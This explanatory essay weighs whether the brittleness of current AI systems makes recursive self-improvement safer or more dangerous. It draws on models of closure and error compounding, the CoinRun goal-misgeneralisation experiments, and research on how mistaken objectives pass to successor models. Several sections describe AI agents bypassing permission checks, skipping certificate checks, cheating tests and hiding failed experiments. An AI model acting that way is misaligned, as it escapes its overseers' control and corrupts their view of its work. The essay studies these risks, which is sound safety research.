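# Whether brittleness in today's AI is reassuring or alarming for recursive self-improvement

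## What self-improvement and brittleness mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. AI companies now use their existing models for much of the work of developing new ones. These models are capable but brittle, meaning that they fail unexpectedly when conditions differ slightly from those in which they do well. Some people find this brittleness reassuring, because an AI that keeps making mistakes should not be able to sustain runaway self-improvement. Others find it alarming, because such an AI would pass its mistakes on to its successors, including mistakes about what to aim for, and amplify them faster than people could notice.

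### From Good's machine to present practice

The mathematician Irving John Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, gave the classic account of recursive self-improvement. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, usually dated to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Earlier, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had written that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. But his argument starts from a machine with no weak spots. The machines of 2026 surpass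 people at some tasks and fail at others, and we can't conclude from his argument what will happen when machines like that start designing their successors.

Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement". The Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies apply it to any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* takes the strict view that a system must design and develop its own successor without people, and adds that no system does so yet. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Conitzer (2026) asks whether the term should also apply when people still carry out some of the steps,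 which he notes already seems to be happening. The broad sense suits a dispute about errors because the people who remain in the process help catch them.

Much of what researchers call self-improvement is not recursive. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of self-improvement. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that works through programming tasks by using tools and reacting to the results, finds that it can finish a repair by bypassing a permission check. In local improvement, the system revises its work within one task and keeps nothing, so the shortcut disappears when the task ends. In persistent adaptation, it keeps the change for later use in its memory, its tools or the model's numerical weights. The agent now stores the shortcut as a reusable skill, and a model that trains on its work may learn the shortcut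 too. In recursive development, the system changes the procedure that generates, judges or admits future changes. The agent might rewrite the scoring of repairs to reward speed and ignore permissions, and the process would then favour shortcuts that nobody has thought of yet.

Most published research has stopped short of recursive development. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed, external standard, usually with a person auditing the outcome. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a test for recursive self-improvement. Each version in a line of successors must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its own producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources, and this pattern must hold over several generations. A system that gains ten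 points every round with the same resources would fail this test.

The Los Angeles Times reports that in late 2026 Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development under human supervision. OpenAI has an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. According to OpenAI's *The work now within reach*, people still set the research priorities and judge the results. No company has handed over the whole process.

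### One improvement loop, step by step

An improvement loop is one full cycle, from proposing a change to using the improved system to work on the next one. Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to make fewer errors in long calculations. AI agents read the records of earlier training runs, propose a new way to filter the training data and write the code for it. In this example, people chose the problem. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled researchers at executing a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals.

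The agents then test the new filter by training small models with and without it and comparing the scores. People usually decide what counts as a good score. When Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety in April 2026, people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment themselves.

A verifier must then decide whether the filter goes in. The verifier is whatever decides which outputs or changes to accept, and it may be a test, a model or a person. Anthropic uses all three. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. People also review code, and human review has become a bottleneck. *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field from 虎嗅网, reports that at Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but only 11.9% of code changes involve little human interaction.

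The laboratory then trains the full-size successor with the accepted changes, and the gains from them can disappear at this stage. The result of Anthropic's April project, for example, did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. If the successor passes its final checks, people approve its deployment. It then replaces the older model in daily research and proposes the next changes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes much the same sequence at OpenAI, which starts with ideas and tests, continues with a search for bugs and safety problems, and ends with changes entering training.

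Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns this picture into a ratio. He treats the models, the people, the computers and the evaluation procedures as one system and asks whether a small improvement grows or fades as it passes through the loop. Three quantities decide the matter. The recursive gain, a, measures how strongly a small rise in capability would raise research productivity if nothing were lost on the way. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of that possible improvement that survives checking and integration and reaches the successor. The last quantity, σ, measures how fast further progress becomes harder. Together they give the reproduction number:

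R = χa / σ

When R is above 1, one improvement leads to more than one further improvement of equal size; when R is below 1, it leads to less than one. With invented figures of a = 1.5 and σ = 0.6, R is 1.25 if half of the possible gain survives, and improvements amplify from loop to loop. If so many changes fail their checks that only 30% of the gain survives, R falls to 0.75 and improvements die away. Closure is different from autonomy. Burtsev points out that a process involving many people can have high closure if they check and integrate work efficiently, and that a highly autonomous process can have low closure if its outputs keep failing evaluation.

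### Four things that people call brittleness

The word "brittleness" often covers more than sensitivity to changed conditions. People also use it loosely for random slips, where a system succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails on the next. The usual measure of progress, a model's time horizon, allows for such slips. It is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a rate of 50% for its headline figures. When Anthropic credits Claude Opus 4.6 with 12-hour tasks, it means tasks of that length at which the model fails about half the time. Repeated attempts can cancel some random error, but they do not remove systematic error, which has the same direction each time. How the two kinds of error behave over many rounds of training is a separate question.

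Uneven ability is a separate problem. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) describes tools that excel at some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, but in these systems it does not. Mitchell cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that there is no easy fix. An uneven system can still be consistent, however. It may fail at the same kind of problem every time, in which case a laboratory that knows about the gap can avoid using the system for those problems.

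Brittleness in the strict sense is failure under changed conditions, and it takes two forms. In a capability failure, the system fails at what it is trying to do. For example, a coding agent given unfamiliar tools might produce programs that do not run. In goal misgeneralisation, the system stays competent in the new conditions but pursues an objective its makers did not intend.

Specification gaming and objective drift are easy to confuse with goal misgeneralisation. Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, as when a program passes its tests because it contains the expected answers. There the measure is at fault, whereas a system can misgeneralise even when its makers specified the reward perfectly, and it then scores badly on that reward in the new conditions. Objective drift is a change over successive generations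 in what a system pursues or in the limits it keeps to. Gong and colleagues call it "intent drift" and give the example of a research agent that comes to prioritise publishable findings over independent replication.

### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations that an agent can remain competent in a new setting while pursuing the wrong objective. The experiments used small game-playing agents that learn from reward by trial and error. In CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters then placed it at random, the agent still avoided the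 hazards but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

An agent that dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level shows a capability failure. If it misses the coin but arrives safely at the far wall, it shows goal misgeneralisation, since its skills still work in the new conditions but it uses them to move right rather than to reach the coin. Moving right and reaching the coin had gone together in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish them, and moving right was apparently easier to learn.

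A score alone may not be enough to tell which failure has occurred. In a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels once the coin could appear elsewhere, while a simple baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come only from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. So although a somewhat clumsy agent seeking coins could get the same score, the score gives little reason to think that the trained agent was seeking coins at all.

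Langosco and colleagues ask whether an agent's path is better explained by a policy that pursues some reward or by one that pursues none. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward but the goal-directed explanation fits better. In a simple grid world, this method estimated the probability that a path was goal-directed at 0.9999 for a misgeneralising agent and 0.0674 for an agent whose capability had failed. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so no ready version exists for a modern language model.

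Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the fault. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level coped with coins anywhere. The fault was harder to fix in a companion experiment with mazes, where the agent kept heading for the corner where its target usually lay until the experimenters varied the target's position quite widely. All these remedies depend on knowing which two things the training had failed to separate.

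The agent in CoinRun also learned with the help of a critic, a component that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic assigned the highest value to touching the end wall, but the agent had learned simply to move right. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached it. So the objective changed between the reward and the critic, and again between the critic and the agent. This happened within one training run, so it doesn't demonstrate objective drift across generations, but it does show a learner ending up with a different objective from the component that guided it.

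### Which failures each argument needs

The reassuring argument is based on failures that stop things from working. Random slips, gaps in ability and capability failures spoil experiments and produce changes that fail their tests. In Burtsev's terms, these failures lower operational closure, and if they lower it far enough, the reproduction number falls below 1.

The argument for alarm applies only to a system that works. An agent that always runs right would pass every test in which the coin is at the right-hand end, and a laboratory that relied on such tests would accept it as a successor. Closure would stay high and the loop would continue, because the reproduction number measures gains in capability, not what the successor pursues. Langosco and colleagues write that capability failures risk accidents due to incompetence, while an agent that competently pursues the wrong objective can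 use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The division is less clear when the verifier is itself a fallible model. A verifier's blind spot is the share of real errors that it accepts as correct. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had one language model check other models' solutions to school mathematics problems without seeing the right answers. Its blind spot rose from 12% for the smallest model it checked to 55% for one 28 times larger, whose mistakes were subtler. Rajput and colleagues then ran a loop that retrained a mid-sized model on corrections to the answers the verifier had rejected. The model got worse, which fits the reassuring argument. But the error rate calculated from the verifier's judgments stayed near 3% while the true rate swung between 14% and 32%, which fits the alarming one. The models were small and there was only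 one training run, so the exact figures could shift, but the gap is too wide to attribute to chance. An incapable model can therefore slow the loop if it generates the proposals, because fewer of them work, or mislead the people running the loop if it is the verifier, because it accepts more bad proposals.

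## The argument that error-prone systems cannot sustain the loop

The reassuring argument has three premises, which its holders put in different words:

1. A loop that runs without people needs long chains of correct work. The futurist Ramez Naam wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous self-improvement would require an AI to "string together a great many research tasks reliably", over projects that take people weeks or months.
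2. Errors multiply along the chain, so a system that is nearly always right about a single step will often be wrong somewhere in a long project.
3. The losses outweigh the gains. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects so much friction that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

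If all of this is true, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the loop fades.

### How errors multiply along a chain

Suppose a project has 100 steps, every step has to be right, and the system gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Now suppose a check after each step catches nine errors in ten, and the system repairs whatever the check catches. Only one step in 1,000 then contains an uncorrected error, and the chance of a correct project rises to about 90%, the same as for an unchecked system that makes a tenth as many errors.

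The same sum for other reliabilities and lengths gives these chances of finishing without an uncorrected error:

| Steps right first time | 100 steps, no check | 100 steps, with check | 1,000 steps, no check | 1,000 steps, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% | almost 0 | 0.7% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% | 0.004% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% | 37% | 90% |

A project ten times as long cancels the benefit of the check. This is why the argument puts so much weight on length.

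Naam takes his evidence from OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, in which the company's models succeeded without human intervention on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If a 40-hour project consisted of 160 such tasks in a row, one per quarter-hour, the chance of completing it without help would be about 3 in 100 billion. A check that caught 90% of failures would raise the chance to 10%, and one that caught 99% would raise it to 80%.

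These figures make the models look worse than they are, because the 86% excludes tasks that the models finished with some help. Whoever stepped in to help had noticed the problem, so the remaining 14% measures how much help the models need rather than the share of errors that reach the finished work. It does count against a loop that runs without people, which is the kind Naam has in mind.

Naam also compares these records with the usual benchmark. METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours. OpenAI's research records for the first seven months of 2026 give a time horizon of roughly 15 minutes at the same success rate. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, so the ratio between the two figures means little. But real research seems to contain many more places to go wrong than the benchmark does.

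Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. Real errors often cluster. A system might misread its instructions in one project out of 100, get every step of that project wrong, and make no other mistakes. Its reliability would average 99% per step, yet it would complete 99% of its projects correctly. For a given average reliability, a long chain of steps is more likely to succeed when errors cluster than when they are independent.

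Clustered errors do harm when the system and its checker share them. Two copies of one model may well overlook the same things, so a checker that performs well on other errors will miss many of the ones that occur. Rajput and colleagues found a blind spot of 55% in one model. At that rate, the 100-step project would succeed about 58% of the time, well short of 90%.

The sum also assumes that a system can repair an error once a check finds it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a study in which Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues gave AI agents open research questions. The agents' own reviews identified many of the errors of judgement that expert reviewers later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction.

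However, a laboratory can repeat a project that fails. With a 37% chance of success, five independent attempts give about a 90% chance that at least one succeeds, at up to five times the cost. A failed experiment uses computing time but leaves the existing model unchanged. Repetition only helps if the laboratory can recognise the successful attempt, and it is useless when the chance of success is 3 in 100 billion. A very long chain of steps therefore needs checks along the way, though a test at the end can be enough for a chain of moderate length.

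### When the losses outweigh the gains

A loop can lose most of its work and still grow if the rest is valuable enough. Burtsev's reproduction number, R = χa/σ, expresses this trade-off.

Burtsev measures capability, x, by how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become at a fixed standard of quality. He takes the natural logarithm of the old cost divided by the new cost and averages it over the tasks, so halving every cost adds about 0.69 to x. Capability then grows at the rate

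dx/dt = r · f(x) · e^Φ

Here r is the baseline speed of research, which depends on things like money, computers and human effort. The function f(x) falls as the easier discoveries run out, and the hardening rate σ is the proportional fall in f for each unit of capability gained. The last factor, e^Φ, is the boost that AI gives to research. It depends on capability at a time τ earlier, because an improvement takes that long to pass through testing and training and produce a more capable research system. If nothing were lost in this process, one extra unit of capability would raise Φ by the recursive gain, a. Since only the fraction χ survives, Φ rises by χa.

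Suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of its expected path, by an amount ξ. It now faces harder problems, which slows it down in proportion to σ. It also has a better research system, which speeds it up in proportion to χa once the delay has passed. If v is the current speed of progress, the lead changes at the rate

dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vχa · ξ(t − τ)

The lead grows if χa is larger than σ (R is above 1) and shrinks if χa is smaller (R is below 1).

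If a/σ is 2, a closure of 0.4 gives an R of 0.8 and improvements die away, while a closure of 0.6 gives an R of 1.2 and they amplify. The break-even closure is σ/a, which here is 0.5. A laboratory at 0.4 could cross it by recovering a fifth of the possible gain it now loses, without any new idea about how to build AI.

Crossing the threshold does not necessarily produce dramatic growth. When research is very fast compared with the development cycle, a lead multiplies by R in each cycle, and more money or computing power cannot make it grow faster. If R is 1.2 and a cycle lasts half a year, the lead takes almost two years to double. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also makes cycle length central, because growth can approach infinity at a definite date only if that length falls rapidly towards zero. Errors lengthen the cycle when people have to redo work, but even with a reliable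 system, training its successor would still take time.

Progress can also be fast when R is below 1. The ratio does not include the baseline speed r, so a laboratory can move faster by spending more while its feedback remains damped. Damped feedback also speeds progress. Burtsev illustrates this with two invented capability levels, one for artificial general intelligence (broad competence across important tasks) and a higher one for superintelligence. His model reaches them after 24 and 96 years without feedback, and after about 21 and 74 years with weak feedback, although R never rises above roughly 0.2. He took the 24 years from surveys of experts and chose the other values to show different kinds of behaviour, so the dates are not forecasts. Even if the reassuring argument is sound, it rules out only self-amplification, and AI could still bring superintelligence forward by decades.

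Another of his scenarios separates the effect of errors from the effect of harder problems. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises as the systems become more capable, while σ rises as research approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve. R starts at 0.75. By his formula, it passes 1 when closure reaches about 0.75, peaks near 1.06, and drops below 1 again about 30% of the way to the limit. Closure is then about 0.95, so almost every possible gain reaches the successor, but the loop still fades because the remaining problems have become too hard. A new research method could raise the limit and start another period of amplification.

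Besides lowering closure, brittleness can reduce a, because an AI system with large gaps in its abilities is less useful for research. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ for a real laboratory, so the model shows what must be true for the argument to hold, but not whether it is true.

### What would remain if the systems were reliable

Much of the sceptics' case doesn't depend on errors. Lambert's first source of friction comes closest to doing so. AI agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's score on a test, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. He reckons that over 90% of the difficulty in the last phase of training is in gaining the final 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected automated searches for better model designs to transform the field, but they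 never changed his job. He expects language models to have a larger effect, but not to replace the intuition of the best researchers soon.

This is partly about brittleness, because an agent that does well on one measure can fail when the task becomes broader. It is also about the size of the search, since even a researcher who never made a careless mistake could pick the wrong problem.

Lambert's second worry is coordination. Agents that run on similar models tend to come up with similar solutions, so the ten-thousandth agent adds much less than the tenth, and all of them depend on human supervision. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and some can direct 30 or 40, but Lambert doubts that many people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. By September 2026, a few organisations, OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, were using thousands of agents at once, according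 to *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026). Those agents were spread over many employees, however, and their number does not show how much the last thousand contributed.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam writes that adding agents can solve many problems faster, but in the experiments he reviews, the benefit on harder problems shrinks quickly and may stop altogether. He adds that there is less experimental data than he would like. Shared blind spots could explain part of this pattern, and that part would be a form of brittleness. But if a problem cannot be divided into parts, making the agents more reliable would not help.

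Lambert's remaining friction is political. Companies have limited computing power, and people decide who gets it. He considers this a small effect, but doubts that anyone will hand billions of dollars' worth of equipment to AI systems to run experiments from start to finish. Executives would presumably be more willing to trust a system that rarely failed, but research projects can compete for the same computers even when they are free of errors.

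Naam doubts that the self-improvement loop can sustain itself, mainly because of diminishing returns. He thinks AI gets harder to improve at every step, even for systems that do all the research and coding themselves. He estimates that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away, though he warns that better data could change the figure. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* lists four arguments from Naam's essay, only the first of which is about brittleness: AI can automate only short pieces of research; each rise in capability gives a smaller increase in speed; faster progress needs exponentially more money and computing power; and there was no sign yet of acceleration.

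If Naam's estimate carries over to Burtsev's ratio, R is now between 0.1 and 0.2. Closure cannot exceed 1, so raising it could make up a fivefold shortfall only if laboratories now lose at least four-fifths of the possible gain, or nine-tenths for a tenfold shortfall. Greater reliability might also raise a, by letting the models take on research they can't do today. But if Naam is right about the size of the gap, fixing errors is unlikely to close it.

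Other sceptics rely even more heavily on diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Noahpinion summarises, find that each unit of AI progress has required more resources than the one before, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points to biological evolution, which can improve its own machinery, including mutation rates and the choice of mates, yet has never produced a runaway explosion. On this view, something eventually limits every feedback loop. That may well be true, but it does not establish how far AI can improve before it reaches a limit.

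Kapoor and Narayanan have put less emphasis on errors over time. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they used a "capability-reliability gap" to explain slow progress in applications. The game-playing program AlphaZero could improve in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to go through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving, because mistakes on the road are dangerous. They allowed that self-improvement might be possible, but thought AI research was more likely to be automated gradually than all at once.

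Their 2026 study found that current agents lacked the judgement for open-ended research. Even if that changes, they expect other bottlenecks, such as limited computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. They appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design under which the parts of a job that cannot be sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole job then goes only 4.8 times as fast, and speeding up the 80% further could not raise that figure above 5. If half of the slow part consists of people checking the AI's work, a system that needed no checking would raise this ceiling from 5 to 10 but not remove it.

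In September 2026 Narayanan went further and set the agents' weaknesses aside, because developers might soon overcome them. He expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, and people to do the essential work between tasks, which is hard to formalise. He also thinks that science as a whole can slow down even as individual researchers become more productive, and that the slowdown could get worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas become more alike. On superintelligence, he concluded that "the bottlenecks are external".

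Self-improvement could still matter even if this argument is right about today's systems. In a July talk at a machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that his account of AI as a gradually spreading technology holds unless something like recursive self-improvement causes a break with the past. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they take the possibility seriously and want to test it. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones.

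So if models became perfectly reliable, part of Lambert's argument would no longer apply, but most of Naam's and Narayanan's arguments still would. People who find AI's strange mistakes reassuring therefore cannot simply adopt these writers' conclusions.

### How checks can carry a loop over the threshold

The main reply to the reassuring argument is that an unreliable system can be part of a reliable process. People and tests check a model's work before it reaches the successor, and closure depends on what they let through and what they help repair. In the example with a/σ = 2, if closure is the share of projects that come out right, a system that is 99% reliable per step and works alone on 100-step projects has a closure of 0.37 and an R of about 0.7. Adding the check that catches nine errors in ten raises closure to 0.9 and R to 1.8, so improvements amplify even though the model itself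 is no better. Real closure would be lower because some changes pass their tests but don't help at full scale.

Naam expects superhuman AI in fields where a machine can tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly and produce unlimited training data. He thinks the most formal parts of mathematics have already reached this stage. One of his examples is OpenAI's AI-generated proof that resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. When a computer can check every line of an argument, a system can make many false starts without damaging the result.

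An important disagreement is therefore how much AI research resembles mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion quotes, thinks the two are closely alike because both reward great persistence in finding results that are within reach. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that companies already use agents productively to make existing systems faster and more efficient, where success is easy to measure, but they don't think these gains will lead to explosive progress. Researchers have no quick way to test their choice of a new direction, and a mistake may take months to show.

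Some evidence suggests that error-prone systems can still be very useful. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This finding weakens Naam's claim from September that no acceleration was visible. It doesn't show that R is above 1, because spending on computing power was also growing quickly and even damped feedback speeds up research.

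Human reviewers can also check only so many changes, and Burtsev notes that closure may fall as the volume of work rises. If reviewers are already fully occupied, more proposals improve the successor only if they replace worse ones. Projects may also have to get longer as research advances. For a system that is 99% reliable per step and has the same check, going from 100 steps to 1,000 cuts the success rate from 90% to 37%. Reliability or checking would have to keep improving to keep closure from falling.

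This gives sceptics reason to expect that a loop might cross the threshold and then fall back, but not that the threshold is out of reach. Models can become more reliable, tests can improve, and laboratories can divide long projects into parts that people can check separately. Brittleness would be a permanent barrier only if no such remedy could raise closure above σ/a. If a/σ is below 1, as Naam's estimate would suggest unless closure is very low, even a system that made no errors could not sustain the loop. Errors therefore decide the outcome only if a/σ is above 1.

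The industry may also reach the threshold before any one company does. Laboratories copy each other's methods, hire each other's staff and use the same software, and Burtsev extends his model to include these links. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Each is below 1 alone, but together their reproduction number is 1.1. A company could then truthfully report that errors were keeping its own loop below the threshold while the industry as a whole was above it.

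The obvious next step for laboratories that want to raise closure is to let AI do more of the reviewing. This would relieve the human bottleneck but let through any errors the AI reviewer misses. Narayanan wants to keep the bottleneck so that people stay in control. He doesn't think people need to approve every task, but he wants enough points in the process where they can still see what is happening and step in.

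## The argument that error-prone systems would pass on and enlarge mistaken goals

The alarming argument starts from the same fallible systems but follows a different kind of error through the loop. It has four premises:

1. Objectives learned in training generalise imperfectly. A system can do well throughout its training and still pursue something its makers did not intend once conditions change.
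2. Successors inherit these objectives. Each generation helps to write the code, produce the training data and judge the results for the next one, so its own mistakes can end up in the successor.
3. Selection rewards measured performance, not purpose. Laboratories keep the changes that score well, and a score may not show what a system was trying to do.
4. The cycle outruns review. AI systems produce changes faster than people can understand them, so the next generation builds on mistakes that nobody has found.

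If all of this is true, a mistaken objective, unlike a failed experiment, persists from one system to its successors. More mistakes are added along the way, and the systems pursuing the objective become more capable.

The CoinRun agent is a small example of the first premise. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that much more general systems, if trained like today's most capable models, could go wrong in a similar way "without substantial effort to prevent it". They could learn to deceive people for higher reward, and to pursue goals that conflict with human interests and extend beyond the situations they met in training. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a more mundane route in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). Developers try hard to build good tests, but sometimes the best way to pass one is to cheat,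 and training on that test then teaches the system to cheat.

Lermen (2026) cites interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The count doesn't show how many of them were worried about systems passing on mistaken goals.

### How a successor inherits a shortcut

Gong and colleagues explain the mechanism by analogy with biological evolution, as variation, selection and inheritance, none of which requires anyone's intent. In their example of a coding agent that stores a way around a permission check as a reusable skill, variation produces the workaround as one of many possible ways to finish the repair. Selection favours it because the evaluator rewards finished repairs regardless of permissions. Inheritance preserves it, first in the agent's library of skills and later in the weights of a model trained on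 the agent's work.

The same process can be written as a formula. Let S(t) stand for everything that persists in the system at round t, including its stored memories, skills, tools and weights. An updater uses S(t) and recent experience to generate a set of candidate changes. An evaluator selects one of them, Δ(t), and the next state is

S(t+1) = F(S(t), Δ(t))

where F is the step that puts the change into effect. The makers' purpose affects the result only through the updater and the evaluator, so if neither takes permissions into account, nothing in the formula protects them. The old state also influences which candidates come up. An agent that already has a bypass in its library is more likely to propose repairs that use it.

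When an agent stores a skill, it can lose the record of the conditions under which the skill was safe. Suppose the agent first made a repair by skipping a permission check in a test environment, where the check protected nothing. If it records the repair as a general method and leaves out where it applied, later agents will use it on systems where the check matters. Gong and colleagues note that this kind of contamination can happen without an attacker. It is also hard to reverse, because deleting the skill doesn't change a model that has already trained on work produced with it, and deleting everything derived from the skill could remove useful abilities too.

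*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that tracked an unsafe habit from one version of an AI system to the next. The system, Hyperagents, has one agent that rewrites both its own improvement procedure and a second agent that does the tasks. The experimenters planted tasks involving websites whose security certificates no independent authority had vouched for. The rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean set of tasks.

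This is good evidence for a narrow version of the second premise. The experimenters deliberately introduced the cause, and the inherited item was an explicit instruction that a person could find and delete. A changed objective spread across a model's weights would be harder to locate. The instruction probably survived the clean tasks because they didn't penalise skipping the checks, and any other fault that the current tests don't penalise would survive in the same way.

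Gong and colleagues point out that a fault shared by a parent model and its successor was not necessarily inherited. The training method might produce the fault each time. A laboratory would then have to change the method, because starting again from an older model without the fault would bring it back.

Inheritance also preserves the limits that developers want to keep. An agent's habit of asking for permission can pass to its successors by the same routes as a habit of avoiding such requests. Mistaken objectives spread only if selection favours them, or at least lets in new ones faster than people remove old ones.

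### Why a test can reject lost ability but miss a changed objective

A laboratory that measures a model's ability tends to catch changes that reduce ability, but it may miss changes to the model's objectives. Suppose a proposed change makes a model worse at algebra. Its score falls, so the verifier rejects the change and the successor never receives it. If another change makes the model more willing to hide a failed experiment but doesn't affect its algebra, the score stays the same and the verifier accepts the change.

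In *AGI Ruin*, a list of difficulties published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky argues that once a system's capabilities start to generalise far, they generalise further than its alignment, meaning the match between its objectives and those its makers intended. A program that doesn't work crashes, and a false prediction fails, but no equally dependable signal shows whether an output is aligned. He thinks human science could solve this problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects that people will have to succeed on the first critical try.

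How much the asymmetry matters depends on how a changed objective affects the score. For example, ten of 100 proposed changes might reduce ability, and five others might shift the system's objective. If the shifts don't affect the score, a verifier that rejects only the ten changes that reduce ability will accept the other 90, including all five shifts. The shifts' share rises only from 5% of proposed changes to 5.6% of accepted ones.

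If the shifts raise the score, perhaps because ignoring permissions saves time, a laboratory that keeps only the ten best changes could accept all five. Half of the accepted changes would then contain a mistaken objective, so selection would enlarge the problem as well as pass it on. If the shifts lower the score, the laboratory rejects them along with the losses of ability.

Developers can therefore reduce the asymmetry by testing for more things. Gong and colleagues recommend including security checks when selecting changes, so that an agent loses marks for bypassing a permission. But testing only catches faults that somebody has thought to look for. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* describes the remaining worry with a mathematical model of selection, in which AI development produces poorly observed patterns that spread until they dominate a system's behaviour. The model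 shows how this could happen, but does not establish that any real system contains such patterns.

Tests can also miss losses of ability. Pu and colleagues cite work in which the score used to accept changes rose while externally judged correctness fell. This supports the reassuring argument, since a loop in which declines are counted as progress will eventually stall. The next generation needs real ability to do its research, so hidden losses should show up later as failed experiments. But a changed objective may never cause such failures if the system still does its research well.

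### How small risks add up

A small chance of a lasting change in each generation can become a large one over many generations. Let p be the chance that a generation acquires such a change, and c the share of changes that people or tests catch and correct before the successor starts work. The chance that at least one uncaught change has entered after n generations is

1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n

If p is 5% and c is 80%, each generation has a 1% chance of acquiring a change that nobody catches. Over 20 generations, the chance of at least one such change is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If the checks catch only half of the changes, the chance rises to 2.5% per generation and about 40% over 20 generations. The table keeps p at 5% and varies c and the number of generations.

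| Share of changes caught | After 10 generations | After 20 generations | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 50% | 22% | 40% | 72% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 5% | 12% |

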